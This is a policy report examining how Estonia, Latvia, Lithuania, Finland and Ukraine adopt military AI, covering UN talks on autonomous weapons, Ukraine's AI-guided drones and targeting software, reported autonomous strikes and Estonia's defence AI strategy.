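# How small frontline states approach military AI and international rules on it

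## Which states are these, and what choice do they face?

A small state that expects an attack from a stronger neighbour has two conflicting interests in military artificial intelligence (AI). It wants the technology soon, because software may do some of the work of soldiers it does not have. It would also benefit from international limits on the technology, as long as they held the neighbour back too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Ukraine are frontline states in this position. Each borders Russia or is at war with it, and each plans its defence around a Russian attack. All five are bringing AI into their armed forces while governments at the United Nations (UN) argue over weapons that choose and attack targets without a human.

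The second interest depends on Russia's compliance. If Russia kept to a limit, its neighbours would face fewer weapons of a kind that Russia can probably build in larger numbers than they can. If they kept to the limit and Russia ignored it, they would lose a means of defence and gain no protection. Some reasons for restraint do not depend on what Russia does. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists loss of control, unintended killings and blurred responsibility among the risks of such weapons. A defender fighting on its own soil exposes its own people to those risks.

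### The five states

| State | Population (millions) | Border with Russia (km) | NATO | EU | Defence spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.4 | about 300 | 2004 | 2004 | 5.11 (2026) |
| Latvia | 1.9 | about 280 | 2004 | 2004 | 4.92 (2026) |
| Lithuania | 2.9 | about 270, all with Kaliningrad | 2004 | 2004 | 5.33 (2026) |
| Finland | 5.6 | about 1,340 | 2023 | 1995 | between 2 and 3 (2026) |
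| Ukraine | about 41 before the 2022 invasion, fewer now | about 2,000 | not a member | candidate since 2022 | about 34 (2024) |

The 2026 shares are NATO estimates of core defence spending, reported in *Defence Spending* (2026) by the International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Tallinn. The three Baltic states have already passed the 3.5% that NATO members promised to reach by 2035. Finland, like many allies, is between 2% and 3%. Members also promised a further 1.5% for related spending by 2035, and Finland's defence ministry expects to exceed that target in 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Finland’s Ministry of Defence says defence and security-related spending will exceed NATO’s* (2026). Ukraine's share is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate for a year of full-scale war, so it is hard to compare with the others.

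Countries this small do not gain soldiers quickly by spending more. According to *On the warpath*, a 2024 study by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, the regular land forces of Estonia and Latvia each had one mechanised brigade, a formation of a few thousand troops, and Lithuania had two active brigades. Latvia planned to draft only about 600 people by lot that year. Yet the three governments had recently made their task harder. Before 2022 they relied mainly on their allies to deter Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine and committed crimes against civilians there, they decided to defend all their territory from the first day of a war, and they no longer accept a plan in which parts of the country wait several weeks for liberation.

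Estonian Prime Minister Michal called Russia's ambitions "a real threat to both Europe and NATO" when he announced the rise in defense spending to 5% of GDP (The Defense Post, *Estonia to Up Defense Spending to at Least 5.0% of GDP*, 2025). In August 2026, Rikard Jozwiak's *Baltic States Arm For Russian Threat As Leaked Letter Shows Growing Fears*, published by RFE/RL, described a letter that shows mounting concern over Russian threats to the region. The three Baltic governments were embracing new technology, but uncertain funding and delayed projects left their readiness in doubt.

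Finland has more people and a far longer border to watch, and until 2023 it had no NATO guarantee, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Ukraine still has no such guarantee. Though it had more than three times as many people before the invasion as the other four together, it belongs in the comparison because Russia outmatches it in people and weapons, because it relies on outside support, and because no other state has used AI so much in a war of this kind. The other four are preparing for the kind of war Ukraine is already fighting, and they study what it does.

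### What counts as military AI

Military AI means any AI that armed forces use, from software that orders spare parts to systems that guide weapons. Much of it does not fire weapons. Decision-support software, for example, sorts drone footage, marks objects that look like vehicles, or ranks possible targets for an artillery commander. A person reads the output and decides what to do.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents usually call these lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. They differ from decision-support software in who or what takes the last step, and the sophistication of the software matters little. A very advanced model that only advises a commander is therefore not a weapon. Creutz points out that a weapon can be autonomous without any AI, by following a fixed sequence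 of actions. Her example is Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack.

The line between decision-support software and autonomous weapons is unclear in practice. Creutz lists Israel's Lavender system among the incidents usually mentioned when international reports discuss autonomous weapons. According to press accounts, Lavender proposed suspected fighters as targets and officers approved the strikes, which would make it decision-support software. But an officer who approves nearly everything a machine proposes, a tendency specialists call automation bias, adds little judgement of their own. The distinction matters for the frontline states because the UN talks concern only autonomous weapons, so a government can adopt a great deal of military AI, some of it closely involved in decisions to kill, without using anything those talks would limit.

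Officials and lawyers describe human control over a weapon by the person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, a drone pilot watches the video feed, picks out a truck and gives the command to strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In automatic mode, a warship's close-in gun fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim, while an officer stands ready to stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. A crew might launch a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives at one it detects, with no radio link to call it back.

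The same weapon can move from one level to another, and the enemy may force the change. A pilot can approve a strike only while the radio link works, and the enemy can cut it by jamming (radio interference that can also block satellite navigation). The drone then either fails or carries on alone. Creutz reports this as one of the main military arguments for autonomy, along with sparing soldiers' lives, freeing manpower and analysing data faster than any person could. In terminal guidance, a common compromise, a person has usually chosen the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming tends to be worst.

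Whether a drone with terminal guidance is an autonomous weapon depends on the definition, and no treaty contains one. The states in the Geneva talks have so far produced only a working "characterization". The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Progress on the characterization was slow. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) described a session in September 2025 at which delegations discussed the chair's revised wording on Thursday and another proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on Friday.

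The states settled on a version in September 2026. Before they adopted it, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said he understood it to depend on what a system "is capable of" doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals to use a weapon's purpose or primary function instead, but did not adopt them. On the chair's reading, an air-defence battery with a fully automatic mode would count even if its designers meant crews to approve most shots.

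In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as one particular enemy formation. If they name only a class of target, such as tanks, and the system works out which objects to attack, the weapon stays within the characterization. A drone sent to destroy any tank in a valley therefore falls inside it. He did not spell out the reverse, but it seems to follow that a drone that a pilot has locked onto one tank probably falls outside. The distinction matters a good deal to an army that depends on terminal guidance.

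### Where governments argue about limits, and what they could agree

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon, including new ones. It requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid harm to civilians that would be excessive relative to the military gain. Its duties fall on states and people, not machines, so someone must answer for what an autonomous weapon does. Governments disagree over whether this is enough. Their positions range from wanting no new binding rules to wanting to prohibit all autonomous weapons before they become common.

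The main forum for the dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its parties meet in Geneva and can add protocols on particular weapons. They used it to ban lasers designed to blind people pre-emptively, which is why campaigners saw promise in it for autonomous weapons too. But the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, and a deal is likely to rest on a low common denominator, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explained. Russia is a party, so it can block any CCW agreement on autonomous weapons.

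The CCW parties took up the subject in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two years later. The group first produced eleven guiding principles. In 2023 the parties gave it the more specific task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The quotation's last phrase let governments work on the same document whether or not they wanted a treaty.

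That document was the rolling text, a draft that the chair, In den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and kept revising as delegations commented. The group held thirty days of formal meetings on the subject over three years, as well as many informal ones. It adopted the result on 4 September 2026. The following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Both descriptions can be true, because the text needed everyone's consent. In November the parties extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules.

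The drafts took a two-tier approach, which has become the usual compromise between a full ban and no new rules. One tier prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with IHL. The other permits the rest under conditions. In the version of December 2025, whose wording changed before adoption, the prohibited tier took in weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and any use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires. For the permitted tier the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it gave that phrase some content:

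- Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, for instance by learning as it goes.
- People should be able to switch it off in time, or it should have a way of disabling or destroying itself.

The draft does not require a person to approve each attack. An army could send a drone out of radio contact and still comply, if it had confined the drone to military targets in a defined area and fitted it with a self-destruct mechanism. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed a stricter version of this approach, which would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An autonomous weapon could not attack a farmhouse that is a military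 target only because soldiers are using it.

Outside Geneva, governments can also turn to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. All UN members sit on it and it votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. By 2023 frustration with the GGE had led some governments to raise the issue of autonomous weapons there, and the committee adopted resolutions on it three years running, though the five frontline states did not vote as a bloc. The resolutions are not binding, and Creutz observes that they mainly refer the matter back to the GGE. One from 2025, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes, called on the CCW parties to "work towards completing the set of elements" for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation". A majority could go further and start treaty talks outside the CCW, but Creutz warns that this might drive away the most advanced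 military powers.

The phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open what kind of document would result. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. They must change their practice and often their own legislation, and other parties can hold them to it. It does not bind states that stay out, even if they took part in the negotiations. A political declaration is a public promise without legal force, so governments can join it quickly, interpret it loosely and drop it with few consequences. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and NATO's principles for the use of AI are both commitments of this kind. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it exempts military systems.

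Creutz expects that advocates of regulation would make more progress with the great powers through non-binding instruments than through a treaty. This is awkward for frontline states, because the rules Russia is most likely to accept are also the ones it could most easily disregard in a war. But a strong treaty negotiated outside the CCW could bind Estonia or Finland without binding Russia.

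## How does Ukraine use AI in its war, and who decides on a strike?

Ukraine uses AI mainly to find targets, to steer drones through the last part of an attack and to sort information for commanders. In most documented uses, a person still picks the target. But that person often decides before the last seconds of the attack and cannot always reverse the decision.

In August 2026 the Defence Ministry said Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike Russian targets, according to LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026). Computer vision is software that interprets images. More than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI-enabled drones, and Brave1, the government's defence technology platform, offered 46 AI products on its online marketplace for military units. These figures count products and companies, so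 they give little indication of how many drones at the front carry AI.

### Why jamming and a shortage of soldiers push towards autonomy

Much of the detailed evidence comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

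The most common Ukrainian-built strike drone is a small quadcopter that a pilot flies by watching the picture from its camera, so soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its weak point is the radio link. Portable jammers that Russian units place around tanks and other valuable equipment cut the signal within roughly 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot tends to lose control just when aiming matters most. Larger jammers cover wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. The picture may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, during which a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

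Onboard software can keep guiding a drone when jamming cuts its radio link. Some larger reconnaissance drones deal with jamming by switching to another frequency when the enemy blocks the first, but onboard guidance also helps with Ukraine's shortage of soldiers.

Bondar's interviewees shared the aim of replacing soldiers in direct combat with machines, although no written strategy set it out. In June 2026 a Brave1 representative told the Kyodo news agency that Ukraine planned to expand its combat use of AI-driven drones by the end of the year, partly to offset Russia's advantage in numbers, according to RYT9's *ยูเครนเร่งเครื่องใช้โดรน AI สู้ศึกรัสเซีย*. Guidance software also makes it easier to recruit pilots. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice.

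An army worried only about jamming can keep one pilot for each drone and let software fly the last few hundred metres. But an army that is short of people will eventually want one person to supervise many drones, which leaves that person less time to think about each target.

### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance is Ukraine's best-documented use of AI. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS how its version works. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target on the screen. When a moving truck appears in an enlarged part of the picture, the pilot flips a switch and the software draws a red square around it. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone into it. In combat, recognition software can pick out a vehicle from about a kilometre away, so the pilot can lock on before the drone enters the jammed area around the target.

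The pilot decides what to attack and when to hand control to the drone. With VGI-9, another widely used system, the pilot can still make small corrections after the drone locks onto a target, as long as the link holds. If the link fails, the drone continues its attack, and a pilot who sees a civilian car pull up beside the target may have no way to stop the strike. Even so, such a drone probably falls outside the Geneva characterization of an autonomous weapon.

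Some Ukrainian products come closer to attacking without a human decision. ZIR, an add-on for strike drones, detects infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks by itself and locks onto them from a kilometre away. Its makers told CSIS they were working towards a system that could fly, find targets and attack them independently within a specified zone. ZIR already has a camera, a small computer and a model that recognises vehicles, which are much of what such a system needs. The main difference is whether the software waits for a pilot to confirm.

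The human role is harder to determine in strikes far behind the front. In June 2026 the Defence Ministry explained how it uses AI in "middle strike" drones, which attack Russian supplies more than 50 km behind the front, where Russian forces can jam satellite navigation or feed it false positions. The drones' onboard computers let them avoid air defences, engage targets and tell real equipment from decoys, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reported that the drones identify targets in the final phase of flight. If such a drone has no working link when it picks out a truck, the people who launched it can only have chosen the area and the type of target.

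Drones with longer range are not always more autonomous. The Lyutyi, which has hit oil refineries more than 1,000 km away, flies part of its planned route by itself, but in early 2025 people mainly flew its final approach by hand. One operator said each mission came with a 15 to 20 page plan that described the target and set out the flight minute by minute. Analysts had chosen and studied the refinery long before launch.

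Ukraine first bought terminal guidance in small numbers, but orders have since grown. In 2024 it began purchasing 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million that Ukrainian companies built that year. One software firm, NORDA Dynamics, had by then sold more than 15,000 guidance units to drone makers, according to a 2024 Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor. Chiu (2026) reported in *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* that in July 2026 Germany was paying for 50,000 FPV drones from the Ukrainian firm SkyFall, with targeting software from the American company Auterion. That September the ministry and Brave1 tested seven manufacturers' guidance modules on moving ground targets and recommended six for purchase, according to Шподарева (2026) in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*.

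Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wants all drones at the front to have computer vision and AI, according to its *Smart weapons*, which gave no figure for the share that already do. A commentator interviewed for LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) described growing use of AI-guided drones and explained why jamming may be becoming less effective. The share of frontline drones with these features has almost certainly risen well above the 0.5% of 2024, but it is unclear by how much.

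### What guidance does to the cost of a hit

Bondar put the hit rate of drones at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80% with it. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated these figures when her study came out, and they are probably the best-known numbers on AI in this war. Several people from different military organisations and companies told her the figures were correct, but she did not measure them in trials. Some of those companies make or sell the software.

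If a share *p* of drones hit their target, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones for each hit. That is ten drones at a 10% hit rate and 1.25 at 80%. The cost of a hit is the price of one drone, including any guidance module, divided by the hit rate.

The Fourth Law's module costs around $50 to $100, including its camera and computer board. The table uses the upper figure and assumes the drone costs $500, a round number for illustration.

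| Case | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, low estimate | 10% | 10 | $5,000 |
| No guidance, high estimate | 20% | 5 | $2,500 |
| No guidance, very skilled pilot | 50% | 2 | $1,000 |
| With guidance, low estimate | 70% | 1.4 | about $860 |
| With guidance, high estimate | 80% | 1.25 | $750 |

For an ordinary pilot, guidance cuts the cost of a hit to between a third and a seventh of what it is without guidance. The result does not depend much on the assumed price. If guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, a $100 module pays for itself on any drone that costs more than $25. The study's other estimate, one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, is consistent with this calculation.

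The third row shows who gains from guidance. Frontline operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50% of the time without it. For the best of them, guidance saves little, and if it raised their hit rate only to 70%, the module would not pay for itself on a drone cheaper than $250. Guidance mostly helps an army get good results from people with little training, which is what an army needs when it is losing pilots faster than it can train them. Fewer flights per target also give the enemy less time to find the crew.

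The figures have other weaknesses. A hit means that the drone reached the target within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a tank that was hit may not have been destroyed. The hits that guidance makes possible are also among the hardest to count, because crews cannot always see what happened. NORDA's chief operating officer told Reuters that jamming around valuable targets often prevented visual confirmation.

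The drones that had guidance achieved high hit rates, but in mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that AI had not yet transformed the war as a whole. It also described Russia's Tyuvik, a light attack drone. As with Ukraine's guided drones, an operator chooses the target and the drone completes the strike. Russian developers announced serial production in May 2025, so Ukraine did not have this technology to itself for long.

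### Target recognition and the Delta system

Ukraine's forces find many of their targets through Delta, a system that gathers drone video, satellite pictures, sound recordings and written reports and puts enemy positions on a digital map. Almost every unit commander can open the map on a phone or tablet. Vezha, a part of Delta, carries live drone video, and the defence ministry's Avengers software searches that video for Russian equipment.

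Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has produced nearly all of the published figures on how well this works. Fixed-wing drones along the front generate more than 50,000 video streams a month, according to the ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, which reports on a 2025 presentation by deputy minister Yurii Myronenko. An earlier ministry statement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, credited the Avengers software with finding 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week. In 2025 the ministry reported that the software could identify about 70% of the enemy equipment in the video and took 2.2 seconds to detect a single object, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*.

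A detection rate of 70% means that Avengers misses about three objects in ten. The opposite error, such as marking a tractor as a military vehicle, matters more for civilians, but the ministry's statement on its smart weapons gives no rate for it. Such errors can be measured. CSIS reported a false-alarm rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a network of microphones used to detect drones and missiles.

Human analysts check and log what the software has found, and commanders then choose what to strike and with which weapon. In early 2025, human operators still did most of the work of classifying events in the video. But the software already ranked the streams by activity, so analysts saw the busiest ones first. This ranking influenced which targets people noticed, although the software did not select targets itself.

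Newer tools also advise on what to do. Marichka analyses combat data, models scenarios and predicts outcomes, but commanders keep the final authority. OECD's *Ukrainian Military Deploys AI System 'Marichka' for Battlefield Decision Support* (2026) compares the system with ChatGPT. In March 2026 the ministry opened a Defence AI Centre, called A1, to bring AI into the armed forces more systematically. Tsvok, Ukraine's defence AI chief, wants a single operating system that recommends decisions at every level from frontline units to strategic command, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. Ukraine also uses foreign software, and former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Palantir's systems helped plan strikes deep inside Russia, according to The Insider.

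All these tools are designed for speed. AI has cut the time needed for tactical decisions from hours to minutes, according to Frontliner's *AI soldier*. Faster decisions can save soldiers under fire and let forces hit a missile launcher before it moves, but they also leave officers less time to consider whether a recommendation is wrong.

### Interceptor drones and ground robots

Interceptor drones fly into Russian drones or explode beside them, and they cost far less than air-defence missiles. AI helps them detect and identify aircraft in ordinary or thermal images, according to a statement from the ministry covered by Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine expands use of AI for counter-UAS and aerial threat detection*. Interceptors account for nearly 30% of aerial kills and succeed up to 95% of the time with AI assistance, according to a photo caption in UNITED24 Media's August 2026 article *Should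 Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The caption gives no method for these figures, and "up to" suggests that 95% is a best case. It is not comparable with Bondar's 70 to 80% for attacks on ground targets.

A person must verify the target in the last stage of an interception. Ukraine may come under the most pressure to relax its practice here, because many drones can arrive at once and leave crews little time to react. Small Wars Journal (2026) described a planned battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need humans only at the last step. Mistakes in interception also carry a different risk, because an attack drone has nobody on board. Hitting one kills no one directly, but wreckage can fall on people, and software might mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one.

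Ground robots may need little autonomy to keep soldiers out of danger. In 2026 they completed more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions, according to the ministry's count in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. They carry ammunition forward and bring wounded soldiers back along roads that Russian drones monitor. Ukrainian units also use them to lay mines and fire on the enemy from a distance (7th Air Assault Corps, 2025). In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all controlled remotely by people.

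Ground robots have gained autonomous navigation more slowly than aircraft because the ground is full of obstacles, but that is beginning to change. In October 2026 the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision presented a module that helps ground robots navigate without satellite signals, according to Militarnyi's *Farsight Vision Presents Navigation Module for UGVs That Operates Without GPS* (2026). Fedorov, who has left office, now runs a project that aims to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026).

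The armed turrets that Frontliner described can detect and engage an enemy within 800 metres. Their software marks possible targets on a tablet, and a human operator decides whether to shoot.

### What Ukraine's rules require

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has said that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. The same statement listed "autonomous target engagement" among the tasks the ministry now entrusts to algorithms. Both can be true if a person chooses the target and software carries out the attack. The "final decision" would then be the last one a person makes, which may come well before the explosion.

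The ministry's current rules also prohibit fully autonomous operation, according to UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet. But the same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Ukraine thus seems to have a working rule for its forces but no public document that defines the terms, specifies who may grant exceptions or sets out what happens after a breach. Bondar had also found in 2025 that neither Ukrainian law nor official policy defined autonomy or autonomous weapon systems, and that soldiers used "autonomous" for almost anything without a crew.

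A ban on "fully autonomous operation" plainly covers a drone that hunts people in a field with no link to anyone. Because the term is undefined, it is less clear whether the ban also covers a middle-strike drone that loses its link and then picks one truck out of a convoy, when a commander had ordered attacks on trucks along that road. The state could permit such strikes and still say that humans decide.

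The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Ukraine, requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law before they use it. The ministry's public accounts of its AI systems cover performance, such as how fast software finds a tank or which modules can follow a moving vehicle, but do not describe a legal review. Ukraine may carry out such reviews in private, as many states do, but outsiders cannot tell how it would assess a recognition model that developers retrain every few weeks to keep up with new camouflage.

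Some critics doubt that a human in the loop adds much. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, called the idea "a nonsensical argument" in an interview with UNITED24 Media. He sees operators under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority, which is in effect automation bias. The worry is reasonable for recommendation software but applies less to terminal guidance, where the pilot finds the target and the software only follows it. Hoskins does not offer his criticism as a reason for Ukraine to stop using AI, because he expects a state whose existence is under threat to use whatever means it has.

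### Who may train AI on Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine's other important rules concern its recordings of the war. Few states have such recordings, and developers need them to train software to recognise targets such as a camouflaged howitzer seen from above in the snow. The ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million frames in which people have marked tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from Delta, and the ministry keeps adding more. Brave1 runs a second platform, the Dataroom, which focuses on intercepting aerial targets. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to it.

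The main condition is that the data stays on a secure platform. Developers send their training code there to run and do not handle the footage themselves, as Myronenko explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. In September 2026 Ukraine agreed to let up to 12 British defence companies train models this way, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (2026). Ukrainian officials call the arrangement a "win-win" because allies get experience they could not otherwise buy and Ukraine gets better systems sooner.

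These terms keep the footage out of Russian hands and preserve its value to Ukraine as a bargaining asset. Ukrainian developers also encrypt the finished software so that Russian engineers who recover a drone cannot easily copy it. But rules about access to footage do not determine what a foreign company may do with a model after training it. A British firm could put a recognition model into a weapon whether or not that weapon needs a pilot's approval to strike.

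The ministry does not control all of the useful data. Some companies train models on footage from their own operations at the front or on videos from social media. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that in June 2026 a company called Enabled Intelligence was preparing to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to train models for swarms that target autonomously.

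### Have weapons killed people without a human choosing them?

Until 2026, the usual answer was that nobody could show that weapons in Ukraine were striking targets without a human decision. In March 2025, Bondar told an interviewer that "killer robots" were not deployed on the battlefield in Ukraine, at least not yet (Nover, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). In May 2026, Creutz still considered it unclear whether such weapons were in use, though she saw human oversight shrinking in some weapons.

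The following month Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a 2024 test to *New Scientist*. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". People had chosen the area, and the drones were to attack whatever they found there. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, so nobody could watch or stop the attack. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit two or so Russian soldiers and a truck.

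If his account is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons by nearly any definition, with no human in the loop. But the evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyy supplies drone technology, so he has some interest in its reputation, and he was speaking at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. UNITED24 Media described his statements in August as the only evidence that such a system had killed soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and treats it as unconfirmed. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) presented the deaths as established fact, but it relied on the same witness.

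Bondar's finding does not refute the story, because she was describing what Ukrainian forces generally used, and her interviews could easily have missed a single secret test. The story also does not prove that Ukraine broke its own rules, since it is unclear whether the present ban already applied in 2024. Ukraine most likely tried such an attack at least once but did not make it normal practice.

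The other main case is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026: Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The *New York Times* reported that AI had guided the drone entirely, and several experts told the newspaper that the system was experimental, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). The drone had been heading for propane tanks at a petrol station but hit a wall and exploded before reaching them. It carried an Nvidia minicomputer, which the company does not sell in Russia but buyers can get through resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

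This case is better supported than the Ukrainian test because the victims are named, the date and place are known, and several outside experts have assessed it. Research by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, published in November as AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, also cites Ukrainian intelligence on new Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets themselves. Molfar and the intelligence services are on Ukraine's side in the war, but the trend they describe is consistent with what happened in Zaporizhzhia.

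A drone can use the same computer and camera to follow a target its pilot has picked or to look for one on its own. An investigator may be able to work out from the wreckage what the drone was capable of, but would probably also need its software, its flight records or an account from the people who launched it to learn whether anyone chose the target.

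## What have Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania adopted so far?

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have bought drones and drone detectors quickly since 2022, but there is much less public evidence of AI in service with their own forces. The three states have to buy for a war that might start soon, in ten years or never, whereas Ukrainian companies can change a drone's software within weeks because their customers are at war and tell them what fails.

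### Estonia's defence AI strategy

Estonia has gone furthest in setting out what it wants from military AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Estonia* (2025) presents AI as a way for a small country with little money to offset Russia's size. The ministry wants AI to speed up decisions, intelligence work and targeting, reduce the time spent on logistics and paperwork, and give Estonian companies something to develop and export. It expects particular benefits in air defence and cyberspace, where attacks often move faster than people can respond. It also sees a use for AI in autonomous weapons but wants a human to make the final decision on lethal force.

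Most of the strategy concerns preparation. The ministry aims to be able to adopt AI systematically by 2030, and says it first needs digital infrastructure that can run AI, common data standards, better training, and closer work with universities, companies and allies.

In 2025 no single office was in charge of military AI in Estonia. The Estonian Military Academy's applied research department had led the work so far. The Cyber Command was looking for ways to add AI to KOLT, Estonian-built battle management software that helps commanders follow and direct a fight. CR14, the national cyber range, was developing a secure environment where companies and state bodies could test AI. The strategy committed the armed forces only to "consider" appointing a chief innovation officer or a chief digitalisation officer, whose unit would write the detailed plan and budget.

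The ministry promised to spend 30 to 50% of the annual research and development budget on defence AI in its plan for 2026 to 2035. That budget is probably small, and the strategy gives no amount in euros. The ministry has made a much firmer commitment to ammunition, setting aside €1.55 billion out of €5.3 billion for 2025 to 2028 on the grounds that conventional weapons, above all artillery, had caused a notable part of Ukraine's losses. The first implementation plan is confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much of the strategy the ministry has carried out.

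### Why Estonian officers were cautious

The strategy came after years of hesitation in the armed forces. In interviews in 2022 and 2023, Estonian officers accepted that AI would matter but doubted that it would transform their work within a decade. They had no overall vision for AI and thought new technology was too unpredictable to plan for more than five to ten years ahead.

The officers' main reason was that a small force has little room for error. A large army can test an experimental system in one brigade. If Estonia spends several years of procurement money on a system that fails, it has few other units to fall back on and may not have time to try again. The officers also had more basic gaps to fill, including armour, firepower and reserves. They saw no single weapon as decisive in Ukraine and put more weight on using many different systems together, in large numbers and for a long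 time.

This caution led Estonia to prefer mature technology that its allies already used. It was open to testing robots with its units, but it judged them by whether they solved a current problem and seldom asked companies specifically for AI. Estonian industry had been building ground robots for years, but some officers saw how fast the technology was moving when British troops brought such vehicles to exercises in Estonia.

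The public was wary too. In a late 2021 survey, 89% of Estonian respondents opposed leaving life-or-death decisions to autonomous military systems, and 62% agreed that AI could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Opinion may have changed since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### What happened to the €500 million

In April 2026 Estonia cancelled a €500 million purchase of new CV90 infantry fighting vehicles, which are armoured, carry soldiers and support them with a cannon. Defence Minister Hanno Pevkur told the public broadcaster ERR that air defence and uncrewed systems would take priority. Many accounts then described the whole sum as moving to drones and air defence, including an August opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, *Estonia’s drone gamble is rewriting NATO’s frontline defense*.

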